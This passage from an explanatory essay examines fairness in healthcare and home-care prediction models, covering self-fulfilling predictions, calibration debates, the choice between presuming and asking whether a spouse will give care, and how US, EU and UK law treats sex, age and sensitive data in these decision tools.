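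Leaving group membership out of a formula doesn't avoid these judgements. In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative published formulas for lung tests that do not use race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that, for Black Americans, these formulas work as if 62% of the gap with white Americans came from harmful conditions such as pollution and dangerous jobs. The expected amount for the invented Black man would be about 3.8 litres, and he would reach 80% of it. If the true share is higher than 62%, the formulas still count some damage as normal, and if it is lower, they make some healthy people look ill. The 62% results from giving four racial and ethnic groups equal weight in the average, and the developers did not choose it.

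### Predictions that make themselves true

If a service acts on a prediction that a wife will do the caring, it may leave her no choice but to do it. In an invented example, a service gives paid help with washing to 100 men who live with their wives and 100 men who live alone. Sixty of the wives also help every day, and 10 of the men living alone get daily help from a relative. A model estimates a 60% chance of daily family help for each married man and a 10% chance for each man living alone. The service then withdraws paid help from everyone whose estimate is above 50%.

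| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Married men whose wives help every day | 60 | 90 |
| Men living alone whose relatives help every day | 10 | 10 |
| Men with no help from anyone | 0 | 10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.77 | 0.90 |

After the paid help stopped, thirty wives took on the work and ten men went without help. Yet the model now seems better at identifying who has help from family.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that the same can happen with medical treatment. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients and uses a model to pick those likely to live longest. The model favours patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have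 helped. They die sooner, and the model appears more accurate than before.

Poor calibration can be a warning sign. In the home care example, the model estimated 60% for the married men, but the service now observes 90%. If the developer updates the estimate to 90%, the warning sign disappears. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, so it did not help their decisions.

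*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* also argues that it is hard to hold anyone to account for the result of a self-fulfilling prediction, because a prediction that comes true gives no sign of error. Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, gives the example of a coma patient whose poor prognosis leads a hospital to withdraw life support. If he dies, nobody can tell whether he would have recovered.

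A self-fulfilling prediction is not always harmful. Some of the thirty wives may have preferred to do the washing themselves rather than have a stranger in the bathroom. The records cannot show how many, so the service would have to ask the wives.

### People and coins

Some philosophers doubt that the gaps auditors measure are signs of unfairness. In a 2020 essay and a 2021 journal article, Brian Hedden imagined people in two rooms who are each given a coin at random. Every coin has its true chance of landing heads printed on it. A predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Hedden thinks nobody could call this unfair.

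| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor has a higher false positive rate and a lower sensitivity in room B, although the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates and that, of the usual statistical criteria, it might require only calibration. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can have troubling results, but he thinks the remedy is often to change the decision based on it or wider policy, such as taxes. For example, a home care service could still predict that a wife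 will help, but pay her for that help.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three colleagues, which argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Coins may be a poor guide to home care because Hedden's predictor can read the true chance off each coin, whereas a home care model has only a record of what assessors decided. Predicting a coin toss also does not affect how the coin lands, but the thirty wives changed what they did.

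Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, also questions calibration, whose defenders say that a calibrated score means the same thing for a woman as for a man. Each woman belongs to many other groups, and the score may be wrong for those. Suppose a model gives 100 married women a 40% chance of needing paid help, and 40 of them do. The score is calibrated for married women as a whole. But if 18 of the 20 women with frail husbands need help, and 22 of the 80 with fit husbands do, the true rates are 90% and 28%. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Checking calibration by sex is still worthwhile, because it shows whether a score is wrong for women in general, but passing that check doesn't guarantee that the score is right for any particular woman.

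### Presuming or asking

A service that wants to take account of spouses could presume that they will provide care based on sex or marriage, or it could ask. In an invented example, 100 men who live with their wives and 100 women who live with their husbands all need care. Seventy of the wives and 55 of the husbands can provide some of it and want to.

| Rule | Couples who lose paid hours | Of these, spouse can't or doesn't want to help | Couples who keep hours although the spouse could and would help |
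|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hours for men with wives | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Cut hours for everyone with a spouse | 200 | 75 | 0 |
| Ask both, and cut hours only if the spouse can and wants to help | 125 | 0 | 0 |

Every argument above counts against presuming from a patient's sex whether their spouse will care for them. Doing so uses a protected characteristic to ration something scarce, ignores facts about the couple that are easy to find out, and exploits an unequal pattern of caregiving while helping to keep it going. It is also less accurate than judging by the spouse's age and health.

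Assuming that a spouse will provide care treats husbands and wives alike, but in this example it wrongly takes hours of care from 75 couples, more than either of the other rules. The Dutch rule on usual care was somewhat better because it excused spouses who were unable to help, but it could still push a reluctant wife into caring and record her as willing.

The best reason for counting a spouse's help is that other people need the hours. If the 125 couples with a willing spouse each gave up 10 hours a week, the service could give 14 hours a week to another 89 people who live alone. Eidelson describes a general duty to avoid making things worse for people who are already badly off. By that standard, a widow with nobody to help her has a stronger claim than a man whose wife is glad to help him. However, the service saves money because the wife works unpaid, and it would be fairer to give her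 something in return, such as a payment or regular weeks off.

Asking spouses about providing care works only if they can say no. An assessor should see each spouse alone, since a woman may not admit in front of her husband that she finds washing him unbearable. The assessor should also offer paid help first, because someone who believes there is no alternative will say she can manage. Husbands and wives should get the same questions. Risberg and colleagues note that doctors ask women about their families more often than they ask men, which helps maintain the idea that family is women's business.

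Even then, some wives will agree out of duty. If 10 of the 30 wives who can't or don't want to help say yes, and no husband does the same, the service wrongly cuts hours for 10 couples. That is far fewer than the 75 under the marriage rule, but in all 10 the wife does the extra work. The service could reduce these mistakes by asking again after a few months.

### Asking about sexual behaviour

Questions about sex can embarrass or frighten patients in a way that questions about cooking rarely do. But without its sexual questions, the Denver HIV score depended mainly on whether the patient was a man, so sparing women the questions meant presuming they were at low risk. Offering every adult an HIV test avoids both problems, because nobody has to explain themselves. Offering it to everyone is reasonable for a cheap blood test, but not for PrEP, which only some people need.

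Patients can consent to a question only if they know what the answer is for. A woman who tells her doctor about a new partner so that they can decide together about PrEP wants the doctor to have accurate information. The same answer could harm her if it reached an insurer or led the doctor to refuse her some other treatment. A clinic should explain who will see the answer and what may follow from it, and let her decline without losing care. It should not treat a refusal as a sign of risk. Agreeing to discuss PrEP also does not mean agreeing to let a developer use the answer to train a model for something else.

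The Opioid Risk Tool's question about childhood sexual abuse was unfair to the women whose doctors refused them painkillers after they said yes. Much like the insurer in Hellman's example, the doctors treated a wrong done to the patient as a reason to make her worse off. Protecting a patient from addiction could outweigh that objection if her answer helped predict addiction, but Cheatle's team found that it added nothing to the other nine items.

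Software can infer sexual behaviour from the record instead of asking about it, as Krakower's team did when they used tests for rectal infections as a sign of anal sex. This may bring PrEP to a man whose doctor would never have raised the subject. But a patient who could have declined to answer a question can't refuse or correct an inference he doesn't know about. A clinic that uses such a model should tell its patients and let them opt out, and its doctors should treat a flag as a reason to start a conversation rather than as a fact about the patient.

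If doctors ask about sexual behaviour only when a patient seems to be at risk, they reveal what they think of that patient and miss others, such as a married woman whose husband has HIV. Asking everyone in the same words is less insulting and finds more of the people at risk. Some questions also concern someone else, such as whether a woman's husband has other partners. If he can read her record, an honest answer could put her in danger, so the clinic should ask her in private and could record that she needs regular HIV tests without giving the reason.

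## What does the law allow?

Under American health regulations, a hospital or agency that takes federal health money must not consider a patient's sex when it applies any rule about marital or family status. A home care service that assumed wives would cope, and so cut paid hours only for men with wives, would break this rule. On a plain reading, the rule would allow a service to cut hours for everyone with a spouse, although in the invented example that policy wrongly took hours from more couples.

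Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes with federal funding. The regulations that implement it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), count "sex stereotypes" as a form of sex discrimination.

The hypothetical hospital model lowered a man's score for having a wife far more than it lowered a woman's for having a husband, so a lawyer could argue that the hospital was applying a family rule differently to men and women. The regulations do not mention model weights fitted to records, so a court would first have to accept that such a weight counts as a rule.

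### The American rule on decision tools

A separate provision, § 92.210, covers "automated or non-automated" tools that support clinical decisions, so it applies to paper points scores as well as software. According to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, it also covers tools that determine eligibility for care, but not those used for scheduling or staffing.

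Under § 92.210, a health provider must not discriminate through its use of a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or the other protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter to providers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). A provider could read the published research on a tool, ask the seller what inputs the tool uses, or run a swap test on the patient's recorded sex or age. To reduce the risk of discrimination, it could let staff overrule the tool, audit its results or stop using it. HHS expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice.

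The letter's main example is a kidney formula that gave different results for Black patients. Hospitals could meet their duty by switching to a newer formula that doesn't use race. The Opioid Risk Tool looks like a similar case, because a revised version that no longer adds 3 points for women who were abused has existed since 2019. A clinic still using the old version would probably find it hard to show that it had made reasonable efforts.

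The regulation lists both sex and age, but HHS does not expect the same effort for every characteristic. The letter describes race as "more suspect" and age as more likely to have a sound clinical purpose, so a tool that uses age may need little extra work. The letter does not compare sex with either.

Section 1557 also restricts the use of age, through the regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. These let a programme use age to approximate another characteristic only if the programme needs to know that characteristic, age is a reasonable guide to it, and measuring it directly for each person is impractical. Section 1557's own regulations also ban discrimination based on the age or sex of someone the patient has a relationship with. A service that cut a man's hours because his wife was only 75 would therefore have a legal problem, even though a spouse's age predicts care better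 than sex does. An assessor can ask the wife what she is able to do, so it is hard to call direct measurement impractical.

The duty to look for risky tools applies only to tools with an input that measures a protected characteristic, which leaves a large gap. The tool that predicted medical costs had no race field, and Sybil uses only a chest scan. Only the general ban on discrimination applies to tools like these.

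### What has changed since May 2025

| Date | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | The ban on discriminating through decision tools took effect |
| 1 May 2025 | The duties to identify risky tools and reduce the risk took effect |
| 22 October 2025 | A federal court struck down the parts of the regulations that covered gender identity |
| 23 July 2026 | HHS ended liability for unintended effects on racial groups under a separate law |
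| 28 December 2026 | Makers of certified record software no longer have to explain their predictive tools to users |

The text of § 92.210 has not changed. It is not among the provisions that Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists as struck down in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The family status rule was struck down only where it covered gender identity, so it still applies to sex. HHS can no longer use these regulations against a provider whose tool discriminates against patients for being transgender.

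It is less clear how actively HHS will enforce the duties. Shortly before they took effect, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganising. HHS wrote the letter on reasonable efforts ten days before the change of president in January 2025, so the present leadership may read the duty differently. In principle, a provider that refuses to comply can lose its federal funding.

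In July 2026, HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a rule harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, the change applies only to Title VI. But it follows a presidential order to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Most of the problems in home care and HIV models are unintended, so a woman harmed by a model with no sex field is less likely to get help from HHS than she was two years ago.

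The December change makes the duty to identify tools harder to carry out. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, known risks and measured performance. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), a rule from the HHS office that certifies the software, ends this requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's expected savings.

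Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons, including that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Those staff also have to meet the duties in § 92.210. A hospital can still get the information through its contract with the seller, though a small clinic may not have the bargaining power.

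### Why a true average may be no defence

Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence of alcohol, compared with 0.18% of women the same age. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the figures were accurate but still struck down the law. It held that a government may treat the sexes differently only if doing so serves an important objective and is substantially related to achieving it.

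The Court's reasoning can be put in terms of a prediction model. Of 1,000 such men and 1,000 such women, police would arrest 20 men and about 2 women. A model that flagged every man would have a sensitivity of about 91% but a positive predictive value of 2%. The other 980 men would lose a right because of what 20 men did. The Court called the fit "unduly tenuous".

Two years later the Court decided *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so draw a pension for longer. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but many women do not live as long as the average man, and they had to pay more too. It held that employment law requires employers to treat workers as individuals, and that even a true generalisation about women does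 not justify charging more to a woman whom it does not fit. The Court also noted that men might die younger partly because they smoked more, in which case sex was partly a proxy for smoking.

Neither *Craig* nor *Manhart* imposes a general ban on using sex in medicine. *Craig* applies to governments, including public hospitals and state Medicaid programmes, but not to private clinics. *Manhart* covers employers, including the benefits they provide. Section 1557 covers private clinics that receive federal funding. It bans discrimination but not the use of sex as an input, and its regulations allow a provider to refuse a service that is not clinically appropriate for a patient.

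The extra points for women in the liver score would probably pass the test in *Craig*, because saving lives is an important objective and the points correct for a misleading blood test. A public service that presumed wives could cope as carers would be much harder to defend. In *Weinberger v. Wiesenfeld* (1975), the Court considered a benefit that let a widow stay at home with her child but was not available to a widower. Stephen Wiesenfeld's wife had been the main earner and had died giving birth to their son, and he wanted to look after the baby. The Court ruled in his favour because the law relied on a generalisation about which parent earns and which cares.

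Insurance prices follow different rules. Since 2014, US law has barred health insurers that sell to individuals and small employers from charging women more than men, but lets them charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones. In most states, long-term care insurers can still charge women more, and many do.

A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but let countries allow different prices based on accurate statistics. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer group, the European Court of Justice struck out this exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The court objected that the exception had no time limit, so countries could have put off equal treatment indefinitely. It did not hold that every use of a sex average is unlawful.

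The directive's preamble also states that differences in health care that result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination. A correction for muscle mass reflects a physical difference, but an assumption about who does the washing does not.

### Sensitive data and high-risk systems in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent, the provision of health or social care, and research under legal safeguards. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so a home care model can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but nearly everything else in its records is health data.

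The home care model's household field can be sensitive too. In 2022 the European Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations online, including their partners' names. It ruled that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation have the same protection as data that state it. On that reasoning, "man, lives with a husband" is sensitive data, and so is an HIV model's inference about anal sex from rectal tests.

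The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for services such as health care, systems that triage emergency patients, and many AI systems that are medical devices. Their developers must manage risks, check the training data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties would apply to a home care model that a public body uses to grant or reduce hours, but not to a table of points that a nurse adds up by hand.

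The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems defined by their use, but the EU amended the Act that summer. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports the Council's final approval. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027 and reports that the duties have not changed for them. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system did start on 2 August 2026, which matters for chatbots that advise patients where to go for help.

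Raposo (2026), in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Because of the delay, developers will have no duty under the Act for at least another year to look for bias that causes their models to miss patients.

### British councils and AI summaries

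The Equality Act 2010 binds British councils, but the AI Act does not. A council that gives a woman worse care because of her sex discriminates against her directly, even if nobody meant to, and cannot defend itself by showing that its assumption about women is true on average. Different treatment by age is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Equality Act's rules on services do not cover marriage, so a person who loses hours of care for being married would have to show that the rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The council could then try to justify the rule.

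Suppose a council used Gemma, which omitted more of women's health problems than men's from its summaries in the London study. A woman who got too few hours of care would have to show that the summary affected the decision and that a man's summary would have been different. She would probably never learn that a model had summarised her notes, and she would have no equivalent summary for a man to compare with hers.

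The public sector equality duty helps because it applies before anyone is harmed. It requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken the duty when they used facial recognition cameras to search crowds for wanted people. Nobody had proved that the software was biased, but the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the court held that this did not excuse the police from checking.

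A council that buys software to summarise care notes is in much the same position. It could sensibly check for bias by running a swap test on its own notes. But the duty concerns how a council makes its decision and does not guarantee a result, so a council that found a small bias, considered it properly and kept the software might satisfy the duty and still lose a discrimination claim.

English law is also fairly clear about who should decide whether a wife can cope. Under the Care Act 2014 and its regulations, a council must first work out a person's needs without counting what a carer does. It need not meet needs a carer is already meeting, but if it assesses the carer, it must establish whether she is able and willing to continue. A summary that mentions a capable wife but leaves out what the husband cannot do would undermine the assessment of his needs.

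### Auditing with data that privacy law restricts

An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group to find out whether a model treats groups differently. However, the GDPR requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. A company that never records sexual orientation protects its users' privacy but cannot check whether its model performs poorly for gay men.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

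These conditions protect patients, but the ban on sharing makes it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and the deletion requirement makes it harder to repeat the audit later. The permission in the 2024 text covers developers, while the records usually belong to hospitals and councils. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have extended the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, so anyone relying on it should work from the amended text.

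Hospitals in the EU may not need this permission to check their own tools. Article 9 of the GDPR has exceptions for managing health services and for keeping the quality and safety of care high. These exceptions usually rely on national law, so how far they cover bias audits can differ between countries.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use some sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment, provided they do not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. People can require an organisation to stop using their data for this. The permission covers ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, but not sex life. An auditor could use it to compare an HIV model's results for gay and heterosexual men, but would need another legal basis, such as research or consent, to test its results for women who have had a new partner.

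In the United States, the conflict is weaker. The federal privacy rule for health records lets a hospital use its own records to assess the quality of care without asking each patient, and HHS suggests in its letter that tools be audited in real use. A more likely obstacle for an American hospital is that nobody recorded the information it needs.

A swap test avoids much of the problem because the tester can invent the patients. An audit that includes carers needs real people. If a wife injures her back caring for her husband, the injury is her own health data, and his consent does not cover it. A council that wants to measure the burden its model puts on her would usually have to ask her, and the wives who do the most caring may have the least time to answer.
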